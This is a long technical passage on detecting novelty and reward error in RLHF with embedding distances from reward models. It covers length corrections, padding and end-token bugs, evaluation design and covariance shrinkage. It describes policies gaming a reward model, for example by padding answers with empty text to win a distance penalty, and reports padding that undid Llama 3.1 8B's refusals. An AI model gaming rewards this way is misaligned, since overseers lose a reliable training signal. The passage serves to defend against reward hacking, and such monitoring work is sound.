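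Engineers can also build length into the distance by replacing $\Sigma$ with $C + E/n$, the covariance that the variance formula gives for $n$ tokens. In the Mahalanobis illustration, this makes the expected distance the same at every length. The distance becomes less sensitive for short responses, as it should, because they provide less evidence. If the content shifts by 3 in one dimension, the squared distance grows by 3 at 50 tokens but by 8.2 at 1,000. Correlated tokens would make $E/n$ too small, so an engineer should check on held-out responses that the average distance no longer changes with length. The correction does not remove shifts in the average vector.

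Regression is simpler still. An engineer fits distance as a function of length on familiar responses, then subtracts the predicted distance from the actual one. In the illustration, the expected multiple is $0.67 + 66.7/n$, so a regression on $1/n$ fits exactly. A straight line in $n$ through the values at 50 and 1,000 tokens would predict 1.8 at 200 tokens, where the true value is 1.0, and a negative distance at 2,000. The regression should use only familiar responses, because if it includes responses from a policy whose outputs are becoming both longer and stranger, it will attribute some of the strangeness to length and remove it.

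Averaging the same number of tokens from every response, say 50 chosen at random, gives all responses the same $1/n$ factor but discards most of a long response. In the illustration, the noise variance of a 1,000-token response would rise from 0.1 to 2, twice the variance of content.

Leaving out the first token has almost no downside and is worthwhile whenever the average covers the whole text. For models with large activations at other tokens, an engineer can drop every token that has an entry both above 100 and about 1,000 times the median, which is how Sun and colleagues define a massive activation. But a very unusual token could also meet this definition, and dropping it would remove the evidence the detector is meant to find.

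Subtracting a background distance, as Ren and colleagues do, removes the length effect only in directions where the reference set and the background vary equally. Suppose the background in the Mahalanobis illustration has a content variance of 4 and the same token variance and length as the reference set. An ordinary response's relative distance is then still 2.0 times as large at 50 tokens as at 200, and 0.73 times as large at 1,000 tokens as at 200.

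Subtracting the mean and then scaling every vector back to unit length can make embedding distances misleading. Liu and Shu tried this on 293 short stories from an experiment in which writers who saw an AI system's idea wrote more similar stories. The effect appeared with all three encoders before the adjustment and reversed with all three afterwards. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall mean, so subtracting it left them with short vectors, and scaling those up magnified their random differences. Familiar responses are also close to the reference mean, so an engineer who subtracts that mean before computing a cosine or nearest-neighbour distance runs the same risk. Mahalanobis distance doesn't rescale each vector to unit length, so it avoids this problem.

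Whichever length correction an engineer chooses, they can add a placebo test: at each stage of reinforcement learning, replace every response from the policy with a random familiar response of the same length and compute the average distance again. If the average distance for the policy's responses has changed no more than the average for the replacements, there is no evidence that anything but length has changed. The same test would show how much of the correlation between AdvPO's confidence width and the reward gap comes from length.

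### What length does to a penalty

A length effect wastes some of the reviewers' time when the distance only flags responses for review, but the policy learns to exploit the effect when the distance becomes a penalty. Suppose that, in the Mahalanobis illustration, the penalty is two points times the squared distance divided by its normal value. An ordinary 1,000-token answer then loses 1.47 points and an ordinary 200-token answer loses 2. The longer answer gains 0.53 points from its length, enough to turn an even choice into a 63% preference under the Bradley-Terry model. A correct 20-token answer has four times the normal squared distance and loses 8 points, so it needs a raw score six points higher than the 200-token answer's to match it.

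A policy can collect this bonus by adding ordinary, varied text with no useful content. If the reward model already overrates long answers, the penalty will reinforce that error instead of protecting against it. In a model where the shift in the average vector outweighs the averaging effect, the bias could reverse and penalise answers that need to be long, such as proofs or programs.

Removing the effect of length completely can make the distance miss real reward errors. Suppose the policy's answers grow from 200 to 800 tokens during training because the reward model overrates length. Each answer may look like an ordinary 800-token response, so a length-matched distance removes the one sign of the problem, the increase in length, and stays normal while the reward error grows.

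It is therefore better to measure content and length separately, with a length-corrected distance for content, a second measure for how unusual the length is, and a separate weight for each in the penalty. The second measure should compare the response's length with the lengths of familiar answers to similar prompts, because 800 tokens is normal for a short story but suspicious for an answer to a question about the capital of France.

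## Padding and end-of-sequence conventions

Padding can make a response's distance depend on the other responses in its batch. Processors handle a batch as a rectangular array, so if three responses have 50, 210 and 400 tokens, the software adds filler tokens to bring the two shorter ones to 400. The model computes hidden states for the fillers too, but they don't affect the score or the distance if the software handles them correctly. Mistakes are easy to make, and most produce plausible numbers instead of an error message.

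### When padding changes the hidden states

Padding tokens can go after the text (right padding) or before it (left padding). Developers generally use right padding to train reward models. To generate text, they generally use left padding, because the next token has to come directly after the last real one. A reinforcement learning pipeline often contains both. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) describes one that reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. It uses right padding for reward training. For reinforcement learning, it left-pads each prompt to 512 tokens, samples 53 more, and replaces anything after the end of a summary with padding. The reward model then has to score rows with padding at both ends.

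The attention mask and the position numbers control how the model treats a padded row. The mask has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token, and tokens with a 0 get no attention weight. The position numbers give each token's place in the text. If a row consists of two padding tokens followed by the tokens A, B and C, the mask is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and A, B and C should have positions 0, 1 and 2. Each of these positions is the running total of the mask up to that token, minus one. Software that counts from the start of the row gives A, B and C positions 2, 3 and 4 instead.

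The table shows what happens to the hidden states of real tokens under causal attention. "Absolute" and "rotary" are the two main ways of representing positions.

| Padding | Mask | Positions start at | Absolute | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct or missing | First real token | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Left | Correct | First real token | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Left | Correct | First filler | Changed | Unchanged |
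| Left | Missing | Either | Changed | Changed |

In a causal model, right padding doesn't change the real tokens' embeddings, even without a mask, because no token can attend to a later one. With left padding and no mask, the padding tokens come before every real token and take a share of its attention. Encoders such as DeBERTa attend in both directions, so they need a correct mask whichever side the padding is on.

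GPT-2 uses absolute positions, adding a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. If a response starts at position 350 instead of 0, its tokens enter the first layer with different vectors. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation recommends right padding for this reason. GPT-2 also has only 1,024 position vectors by default, so a 700-token text preceded by 400 padding tokens would exceed that limit if the software counted positions from the first padding token.

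Most current decoders use rotary positions. Before comparing a query vector $q$ at position $m$ with a key vector $k$ at position $j$, the model rotates each by an angle proportional to its position:

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_j k) = q^\top R_{j-m}\, k.$$

With rotary position embeddings, the positions of two tokens affect attention only through the difference between them. If 350 padding tokens on the left shift two tokens from positions 4 and 7 to 354 and 357, the two tokens are still three positions apart. Some long-context variants, however, adjust the rotation to the highest position number in the batch, so one very long response could change the hidden states of all the others, even with right padding.

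Huang and colleagues found that switching between left and right padding in a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model changed the average reward by about 0.0005, while rewards on their validation data had a standard deviation of about 1.9. Larger changes in opposite directions could have cancelled in that average, but the result is what we would expect from rounding.

The padding side also seems to matter little for training. Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Gemma-2 models with each padding side on a set of language-understanding tasks. With causal attention, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 88.4 with left padding and 88.6 with right padding, and the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 90.6 and 90.4. These results don't guarantee that a model's hidden states stay the same if an engineer switches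 sides after training.

### Experiments with unmasked padding

Many open reward models run on Hugging Face's Transformers library, where a model treats padding tokens as real text if the attention mask is left out. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before each of 128 ordinary prompts and computed the cosine similarity between the activations with and without padding, averaged over layers and prompts.

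As the padding grew, the similarity fell most in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen 1.8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. It changed less in newer Llama and larger Qwen models, and least in the Gemma models.

Padding can do harm even when the average similarity is high. Llama 3.1 8B was not among the four most affected models, yet it went from refusing most harmful requests with fewer than 32 fillers to complying with 77.5% of them with 128. An average over layers can hide a large change at one layer, and anisotropy can keep cosine similarities high even when the vectors differ in ways that would greatly change a Mahalanobis distance.

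Himelstein and colleagues also checked whether harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters when all had the same padding. The separation showed no clear trend, although it fell slightly in most models. This suggests unmasked padding moves different texts in similar ways. If so, a detector might still work when all texts have equal padding, but fail when it compares padded responses with an unpadded reference set. The experiments used prompts and chat models, so the shift in a reward model's response vectors could be larger or smaller.

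### How padding breaks each pooling rule

Even when every real token has the right hidden state, the pooling step can go wrong. Take a 50-token response in a row padded to 400. If the software averages the whole row, the result is

$$z = \frac{50}{400}\, z_{\text{real}} + \frac{350}{400}\, z_{\text{fill}} = \frac{1}{8}\, z_{\text{real}} + \frac{7}{8}\, z_{\text{fill}}.$$

If mean pooling includes padding tokens, a 50-token response has one eighth of the weight in a batch padded to 400 tokens and half in a batch padded to 100. Suppose that along one direction ordinary responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while padding tokens have a value of 4. An ordinary 50-token response then has an expected value of 3.5 in the longer batch, 2 in the shorter one and 0 without padding. Short responses look the most unusual, so an engineer could easily mistake this bug for the statistical effect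 of length.

Another version of the mistake is to set the padding vectors to zero but still divide by 400 instead of 50. The mean has the right direction but an eighth of its proper length. Cosine distance doesn't change, so a detector can pass its tests with cosine distance and break when the engineer switches to Mahalanobis distance.

Last-token pooling fails on a right-padded batch if the code always takes the last position in each row, because that position holds a padding token for every response except the longest. The error is hard to notice because the padding token can attend to the response before it, so its hidden state varies with the content and gives reasonable-looking distances, even though reward training fitted the head to a different token.

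With learned attention pooling, padding tokens enter the softmax. If seven eighths of the tokens are padding and all tokens have the same attention score, the padding gets seven eighths of the weight. Setting the padding scores to minus infinity before the softmax fixes this. Setting the padding weights to zero after the softmax would leave the other weights summing to less than one, which shortens the pooled vector.

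Padding tokens on the left have no real token before them to attend to, and some software returns NaN for them. NaN times zero is still NaN, so pooling only the real tokens is safer than zeroing out the padding.

### Locating the last real token

Huang and colleagues take the reward at the end-of-sequence token, which they find by stepping back one position from the first padding token. If the row has no padding, they use its last token. An error of one or two positions can change the reward considerably. In one example from their 1-billion-parameter reward model, the head outputs 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 at the question mark before it, and −1.83 at the word before that.

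Taking the token just before the first padding token works for right-padded rows with a dedicated padding token, but other rows need more care. When a row has no padding, some search functions return position 0, and subtracting 1 gives −1. Python treats −1 as the last position, so the code selects the right token by accident. A row without padding may also be a response that reached the length limit, in which case its last token is not an end-of-sequence token.

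Padding and end-of-sequence often share one token. Tan and Wang (2024), in *1.5-Pints Technical Report*, note that the tokenizers of base models commonly lack a padding token, and they call substituting the end-of-sequence token a common mistake. When the two share a token, the rule stops at the real end token and steps back to the last word or punctuation mark, so the reward in the example above would be 0.24 instead of 0.65. Huang and colleagues also advise against sharing, because fine-tuning usually excludes padding from the loss and a model trained with a shared token may never learn to end its answers.

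Using one token for both padding and end-of-sequence is riskier with chat formats, because many of them put the same end marker after every turn. If that marker is also the padding token, the first match for padding is at the end of the system message or the user's first message, so the pooling rule selects a token in the prompt. Under causal attention, that token's hidden state can't depend on the response, so every response to the prompt gets the same vector, reward and distance.

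The current Transformers source code uses a different rule, taking the rightmost token that differs from the padding token (Hugging Face, 2025). This works for padding on either side. The table compares the two rules for responses that finish with an end token.

| Row | First padding token minus one | Rightmost non-padding token |
|---|---|---|
| Right padding, dedicated token | End token | End token |
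| Right padding, shared token | Last word | Last word |
| Shared token also in the prompt | A token in the prompt | Last word of the response |
| Left padding, dedicated token | Position −1, the end token | End token |
| Padding at both ends, dedicated token | Position −1, a filler | End token |

Some chat formats add a line break after the final end marker. With a dedicated padding token, selecting the rightmost non-padding token then gives the line break instead of the end marker.

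Older versions of Transformers depended more on the padding side. Hugging Face's *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* changed how the library finds the last real token, but left at least one model unfixed. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* later corrected a decoder that still counted the real tokens and subtracted one. For a 300-token text with 100 fillers on the left, that gives position 299, counting from zero, which holds only the 200th real token. The code returned wrong scores without warning. An engineer who updates the library should therefore recompute the reference set or confirm that its vectors haven't changed.

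The current code has several traps of its own:

- If the model's settings define no padding token, the code refuses batches of more than one text. For a single text it uses the last position, which holds the end token. An engineer who then makes the end token double as padding, so that batches work, gets the last word instead.
- The code compares tokens with the padding token in the model's settings. If the tokenizer pads with another token, the fillers count as real text, and in a right-padded row the code selects one of them.
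- If the input consists of word vectors instead of token numbers, the code can't recognise padding. It prints a warning and uses the last position.
- The code returns the reward and all the hidden states, but not the position it selected. A distance detector has to find that position again.

TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, normally trains reward models with these Transformers classes. Its scoring function for PPO has taken the score from the token just before the first padding token, but it starts the search after the prompt to avoid left padding and end markers there. However, the function also builds an attention mask that hides every token matching the padding token. If padding and the end marker share a token, the mask hides the conversation's end markers as well as the padding, which changes the hidden states of later tokens.

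Keeping the mask that the tokenizer creates when it adds padding is safer, because the token's identity alone can't distinguish padding from a real end-of-sequence token. The Transformers library had a similar problem when it mistakenly warned about right padding for Qwen3, whose padding token doubles as another special token. Hugging Face's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* solved this by checking the attention mask when one is available.

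### End tokens and truncated responses

A dedicated end token can improve the reward model itself. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added an "end-of-context" token to every text and predicted the preference score from it. This visibly improved performance, whether or not the model had first trained on a large set of public preferences, such as votes on Stack Exchange answers. They used an existing special token consistently in both training stages.

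Askell and colleagues suggest two reasons why an end-of-sequence token helps. One or two extra words can reverse a statement's meaning, so it helps to mark where the text ends. Without the token, the model also has to prepare a score at every point where the text might end. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite on LLaMA-7B, so the benefit probably depends on how well the model has learned to use the token.

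A shared end token should also help a distance detector. Without it, responses may end in different tokens, such as a full stop, a closing bracket or part of a web address, and some of the distance between two responses reflects only that difference. When all responses end with the same token, any difference between their last hidden states must come from the text before it.

Truncated responses lose this advantage. When generation stops at a length limit, the last token can be any word, and its hidden state may be far from those of end tokens even if the text is ordinary. Suppose end tokens in the reference set average 10 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a truncated response has a value of −2. The response is 24 standard deviations from the mean in that direction, which adds 576 to its squared distance. With 4,096 dimensions and Gaussian vectors, this one direction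 raises the squared distance by more than six of its standard deviations.

When a response is cut off before the end token, a warning from the embedding distance is partly justified, because the reward at the last token is unreliable too. Huang and colleagues call that reward undefined, since reward training applies the loss only at the end token. They replace it with a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages summaries that don't finish within the limit. But checking for the end token detects truncation more reliably than a distance does, and the distance can then be used to measure unusual content.

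Training data may contain no truncated responses. According to TRL's documentation page *Reward Trainer*, the software filters out any pair in which either text exceeds a limit, 1,024 tokens by default, instead of shortening the text. A reference set taken from those data would therefore contain no truncated or very long responses.

Adding a few truncated responses to the reference set weakens the detector. In the example above, if 1% of the reference responses were truncated and also had a value of −2, that direction's contribution to a new truncated response's squared distance would fall from 576 to about 84. But the standard deviation along that direction would rise from 0.5 to 1.3, making other unusual responses harder to detect there. Comparing truncated responses with a separate set of truncated ones is better.

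An engineer can also append the missing end token before scoring. The vectors being compared then all come from end tokens, but the text still stops mid-sentence, so some of the distance will remain. Mean pooling is less sensitive to a missing end token, because that token is only one of perhaps 300 in the average.

Code that shortens responses can also introduce shared tokens. In PyTorch's torchtune library, the function *truncate_sequence_at_first_stop_token* keeps everything up to the first stop token and replaces the rest with filler. The filler is token 0 by default, which is the end-of-sequence token in the Pythia tokenizer that Huang and colleagues used.

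### Why the reference set must follow the same conventions

Suppose the detector takes the end token for every reference response but the last word for every new response, and that this moves each new vector by about the same amount $b$. The squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

$$D_M(z + b) = D_M(z) + 2\, b^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu) + b^\top \Sigma^{-1} b.$$

The middle term averages to zero over ordinary responses, while the last term raises every squared distance by the same amount. If $b$ is half a standard deviation along each of 4,096 uncorrelated directions, the last term is 1,024. For Gaussian vectors, that is about 11 standard deviations of the squared distance, so a threshold set on the reference data would flag nearly every new response.

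If the mismatch affects familiar and unfamiliar test responses equally, the constant term doesn't change their order, so the AUROC can look normal even though the threshold is useless. The AUROC is more misleading when the mismatch affects only one group. For example, if the familiar responses come from a preference dataset and have end tokens, while the unfamiliar ones come from a policy and lack them, the detector could reach an AUROC near 1 from the missing token alone, without detecting anything unusual in the text.

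Engineers can prevent both problems by running reference and new responses through the same code, with the same chat format, start token, end token, padding token and length limit. They should store these settings with the reference mean and covariance.

### A check for batch consistency

A response should get the same vector whatever else is in its batch. Engineers can test this with about a hundred responses, including very short ones, truncated ones and some from conversations with several turns:

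1. Score each response alone, without padding, and save its reward, its pooled vector at the chosen layer and its distance.
2. Score it again in a batch with a much longer response, then with different companions. Use every padding side that the real pipeline uses.
3. Compare the results. For the vectors, divide the length of the difference by the length of the original vector. For the distances, divide the change by the standard deviation of distances among familiar responses.
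4. Print the token that last-token pooling selected. If the reward model has a linear head, apply it to that token's final hidden state, after the final normalisation, and confirm that the result matches the reward.

The results won't match exactly, because computers round after each operation and a different batch shape can change the order of additions. The common bfloat16 format can round a number by up to 0.4%, and these errors build up over the layers. If a difference looks suspicious, the engineer can repeat the test in 32-bit precision, where each rounding error is about 65,000 times smaller. Differences caused by rounding should almost disappear, while a wrong mask or position will cause the same error as before.

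A padding check should compare distances as well as vectors, because Mahalanobis distance magnifies changes along directions in which the reference set varies little. A rounding difference of 0.001 is negligible in a vector of length 100, but if the reference set has a standard deviation of 0.0001 along the direction of that difference, the response moves by ten standard deviations. In that case the padding is correct and the covariance needs a larger constant on its diagonal.

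The comparison can't detect an error that is the same in every batch, such as always selecting the token before the end token. The easiest way to find such an error is to print the selected token. If the reference set contains the same error, the distances are still comparable, but they are computed from a different token than the engineer intended.

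## Testing a layer and pooling choice against reward error

An engineer can test how well an embedding distance detects novelty or how well it detects reward error. Most published AUROCs measure novelty detection, because novelty is easy to label by taking familiar texts from one dataset and unfamiliar texts from another. People who rely on a reward model mostly care about reward error, which is harder to label.

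A large embedding distance and a reward error can each occur without the other. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6, and one response gives the right answer, 102, in rhyming couplets. Its distance is large because it is unlike anything in the reference set, but the reward model correctly scores it above a plain response that says 112. Now suppose another prompt asks when the Thirty Years' War ended, and a response in ordinary prose says 1638 instead of 1648. Its distance is small because it resembles thousands of responses in the reference set, but the reward model scores it as highly as a correct answer.

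### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much detecting unfamiliar images differs from detecting an image classifier's mistakes. They simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the true labels for which images were unfamiliar, then counted how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, the detector still missed more than 7% of the mistakes in at least half of the experiments, because the classifier also got familiar images wrong. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed more mistakes and rejected many images that the classifier got right. For example, one brightness change reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting every brightened image would discard about four correct predictions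 for each mistake.

The altered images are the closer comparison for a reward model, because a reward model can score any response correctly, however strange, while a classifier can't correctly name an object outside its list of classes.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the best at detecting novelty were not always the best at detecting mistakes. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports a similar split in medical models, where detectors based on internal features were better than confidence scores at finding unfamiliar inputs but worse at finding failures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) still describes novelty as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

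Distances perform worse in tests on language models. Vashurin and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores could identify poor answers, translations and summaries from two models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks the average quality of the remaining outputs as the most uncertain ones are discarded. A ratio of 1 means the outputs are discarded in the ideal order, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random. The table gives results by output length.

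| Output length (characters) | Output probability | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

In six of the seven bands, the outputs furthest from the reference set by Mahalanobis distance tended to be better than average. Each band mixes different tasks, so some of this pattern may reflect which tasks have unusual vectors. Vashurin and colleagues also reserved only 1,000 examples per dataset for fitting the distances, which is too few for a reliable covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions.

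### Putting a number on reward error

Rewards have no absolute scale, so an engineer can't simply subtract a quality rating from a reward. One solution is to use pairs of responses in which a judge prefers one, and count a reward error when the reward model prefers the other. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty measures in reward models, adds an interval around each reward:

$$r(x, y) \pm \beta\, u(x, y),$$

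where $u$ is the uncertainty and $\beta$ sets the width. The reward model is "confident" about a pair if the two intervals don't overlap. Suppose the better response gets a reward of 2 and the worse one gets 3. If $\beta u$ is 0.3 for both, the intervals are 1.7 to 2.3 and 2.7 to 3.3, so this is a confident mistake. If $\beta u$ is 0.6, the intervals overlap and the uncertainty has done its job. An engineer could use a rescaled distance for $u$. Very wide intervals would remove all confident mistakes, so the test also has to count how many correct rankings stay confident.

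Pairs don't show which response has the wrong reward. To get an error for each response, an engineer can compare it with ordinary responses to the same prompt:

$$\text{error} = (r - \bar r_x) - a\,(q - \bar q_x),$$

where $q$ is the judge's quality rating, $\bar r_x$ and $\bar q_x$ are the averages for that prompt, and $a$ converts quality points into reward points. Suppose a response has a reward of 4 against an average of 2.5, a quality of 6 against an average of 6.5, and $a$ is 0.5. Its error is $1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$, so it is overrated. Any constant that the reward model adds to all responses to a prompt cancels.

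### Smaller distances with more disagreement

Distance and other measures of uncertainty can give opposite results. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used three values of $\beta$ (0.310, 1.000 and 2.379), which sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. They then optimised each policy further on GSM8K problems against three Qwen3-1.7B reward models, and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the three rewards.

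The paper measures novelty as the cosine distance from the centroid of examples from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The embeddings are mean-pooled "penultimate-layer" hidden states from one reward model. In classifiers, "penultimate" usually refers to the vector that enters the output head, which would be the final layer here, but it could also mean the layer before. The paper gives the size of the reference set only as the square root of the number of training examples, rounded up, so a training set of 50,000 would give 224 examples. It does not report response lengths.

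| $\beta$ | Cosine distance | Ensemble standard deviation | Reward-hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | In between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The reward-hacking score sums, over training, how far the reward exceeds accuracy after each is divided by its starting value. As $\beta$ rose, the distance fell while disagreement and the reward-hacking score rose. If this is right, a penalty on this distance would favour the policies most prone to reward hacking. The paper nevertheless concludes that high $\beta$ pushes responses out of the reward model's training distribution, which contradicts its measured distances.

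The evidence for any trend is thin. Each $\beta$ has only one value, without an error bar, and three values would be in perfect order, rising or falling, a third of the time by chance. The distance and the disagreement also seem to describe different responses. The paper's algorithm computes the distance from the policies before they are optimised against the reward models, while the table of disagreement summarises that later optimisation.

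The reward-hacking score also has problems. At the lowest $\beta$, the gap between scaled reward and scaled accuracy reaches about minus three million. This could happen if the first measured accuracy was zero, because the formula would then divide later accuracies by a tiny constant.

Response length or pooling might explain part of the fall in distance. In a simple model of mean pooling, with one shared vector plus independent token noise, the cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{1 + \rho/n}$. A distance of 0.175 then means $\rho/n = 0.469$, and 0.163 means $\rho/n = 0.427$. In this model, responses about 10% longer would account for the whole change. But the responses seem to be answers to maths problems, while the reference examples cover general topics, so part of the distance probably reflects subject matter and wouldn't shrink with length. To test this, researchers would need the response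 lengths, and distances recomputed with last-token pooling and among responses of similar length.

### The 2023 baseline under distribution shift

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) examined how reward models perform on unfamiliar text and whether the models' outputs can be used to detect it. They used an OpenAssistant reward model based on DeBERTa-v3-large, with Reddit posts as prompts and summaries as responses. They randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the prompts, the responses or both, and raised the probability of a change to make the distribution shift stronger.

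Accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, fell as the shift grew. Garbled responses lowered accuracy more than garbled prompts did, and even completely random prompts lowered it less than expected. The random prompts are a measured example of novel input that adds little reward error.

They also checked calibration, which compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. If the model is 80% confident about each of 100 pairs and ranks 80 correctly, it is well calibrated on those pairs. Garbled prompts had little effect on calibration. With mildly garbled responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavily garbled responses, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on normal text. This doesn't mean the model ranked those responses well, because a model that guesses at random with 50% confidence is also perfectly calibrated.

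Their detector used only the two rewards in a pair:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\big).$$

A higher $S$ was supposed to mean less familiar text. The detector became more accurate as the shift grew stronger, and it detected garbled responses more easily than garbled prompts. Pikus and colleagues chose this detector over embedding distances partly because users of a reward model may have access only to its outputs.

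However, $S$ is high whenever both rewards are low. A working reward model should give garbled summaries low rewards because they are bad, so the detector may be measuring poor quality instead of novelty. It would also fail on the overrated responses that optimisation tends to find. Two ordinary rewards of 1 give $S = -1.7$, while two inflated rewards of 9 give $S = -9.7$, so the overrated pair looks more familiar. Pikus and colleagues say that random word changes don't represent all distribution shifts, and they list changes of style and subject as future work.

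### A test to run

A useful test covers every combination of layer and pooling rule and measures novelty and reward error separately. For a 32-layer reward model with three pooling rules, it could go as follows:

1. Run each response through the model once, after checking batch consistency, and save its last-token, mean and attention-pooled vectors at every layer. With 4,096 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, the 96 vectors take about 0.8 MB per response.
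2. For 500 prompts, keep the highest-scoring response out of $N = 1$, 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples. Add responses from several stages of reinforcement learning, if possible.
3. Have an independent judge rate every response, along with several ordinary responses to each prompt, and compute the reward errors. Label the most overrated fifth as errors.
4. Compute the distance for each of the 96 combinations, and its AUROC for separating the overrated responses from the rest. Compare only responses from the same stage of optimisation and the same length band.
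5. Choose the layer and pooling rule on one kind of shift and report the AUROC on another, with different prompts.

The judge must not share the reward model's errors. For maths and code, checking the answer or running the program is best. Elsewhere, human ratings are safer than a model trained on the same preferences as the reward model, because if the judge also overrates long answers, the labels will not show that they were overrated. Random mistakes by the judge matter less but still lower the measured AUROC. If there are equal numbers of overrated and sound responses and the judge mislabels 10% of each at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 drops to 0.74.

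In AdvPO's correlation, anything that rises steadily during training, such as response length, would seem to predict reward error. Comparing responses from the same stage of optimisation avoids this weakness.

Length bands prevent the same mistake within a stage. Suppose 20 of 100 short responses and 80 of 100 long responses are overrated. A distance that only separates long responses from short ones would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the whole set but 0.50 within each band. To combine the bands, an engineer can divide the number of correctly ordered pairs across all bands by the number of pairs compared within them, which gives little weight to bands with few pairs.

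The reward itself is also an important baseline because it can correlate with its own error. If quality and reward error are independent and have equal variance, that correlation is 0.71. A distance is useful only if it improves on predictions of error from reward and length. An engineer can check this by fitting one model that predicts error from reward and length and another that also uses the distance, then comparing them on new prompts.

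The last step checks whether the chosen layer and pooling rule work for more than one kind of novelty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) selected the directions in an image model that were best for detecting one unfamiliar dataset. With those directions, Mahalanobis distance detected that dataset better but others worse. An engineer could choose the layer and pooling rule using garbled text and unfamiliar topics, test them on responses optimised against the reward model, and then swap the two sets and repeat.

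Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images to see how well any detector could separate them. An engineer can do the same for each combination of layer and pooling. If the classifier separates familiar from unfamiliar responses and the distance doesn't, the vectors contain the information but the distance doesn't capture it well. If the classifier fails, the information may be missing, but the distance may still work. For example, when familiar responses lie near 0 along some direction and unfamiliar ones lie equally often near −5 and 5, a linear classifier on that direction does no better than chance, while Mahalanobis distance separates them almost perfectly.

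It may help to leave examples that the reward model gets wrong out of the reference set. Guérin and colleagues built one simple detector from a classifier's training images. When they removed the images the classifier got wrong, the share of errors the detector caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

### A covariance matrix with too little data

With 1,000 reference responses, a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix has no inverse, because the responses don't vary in at least 3,097 directions. Common software may return a pseudo-inverse, which ignores those directions. A response could then differ greatly from the reference responses in about three quarters of the space without any effect on its distance.

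Adding a tiny constant to the diagonal causes the opposite problem. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the constant is 0.01. Each direction without data then adds about $1/0.01 = 100$ to the squared distance of a new, ordinary response, for a total of about 310,000. The reference responses have squared distances of about 1,000. Nearly all of the new response's distance comes from the directions without data.

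Having slightly more responses than dimensions is not enough either. For Gaussian vectors, the average squared distance of a new familiar response, divided by the average for the reference responses themselves, is

$$\frac{n+1}{n-d-2},$$

where $n$ is the number of reference responses and $d$ the number of dimensions.

| Reference responses, with $d = 4096$ | New familiar responses, relative to the reference set |
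|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.5 |
| 8,192 | 2.0 |
| 40,960 | 1.1 |

With 5,000 reference responses, a threshold set on the distances of those same responses would flag almost every new response. Setting the threshold on held-out familiar responses fixes this, but the estimated covariance matrix remains inaccurate. Even with 8,192 responses, estimates of equal true variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so the distance gives some directions over 30 times as much weight as others purely by chance.

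Shrinkage makes the estimate less extreme by mixing it with a simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-a)\,\hat\Sigma + a\,v I,$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance, $v$ is its average variance per dimension, $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. In the example with 1,000 responses, $a = 0.5$ gives the directions without data a variance of 0.5, so each adds about 2 to an ordinary response's squared distance instead of 100. The cost, as with any constant on the diagonal, is lower sensitivity where familiar responses really do vary little. An engineer can choose $a$ without any unfamiliar text, by finding the value that gives held-out familiar responses the highest probability under a Gaussian distribution.

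Dimension reduction avoids estimating most of the matrix. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the reference responses vary most, and the engineer computes the distance in only the top 100, for example. If the engineer finds those directions using separate data, 1,000 reference responses are enough to bring the ratio in the formula down to 1.1. But the distance then misses novelty outside those directions. The engineer can add a second measure for the part of the vector outside them, much as the caution penalty measures distance from a familiar subspace.

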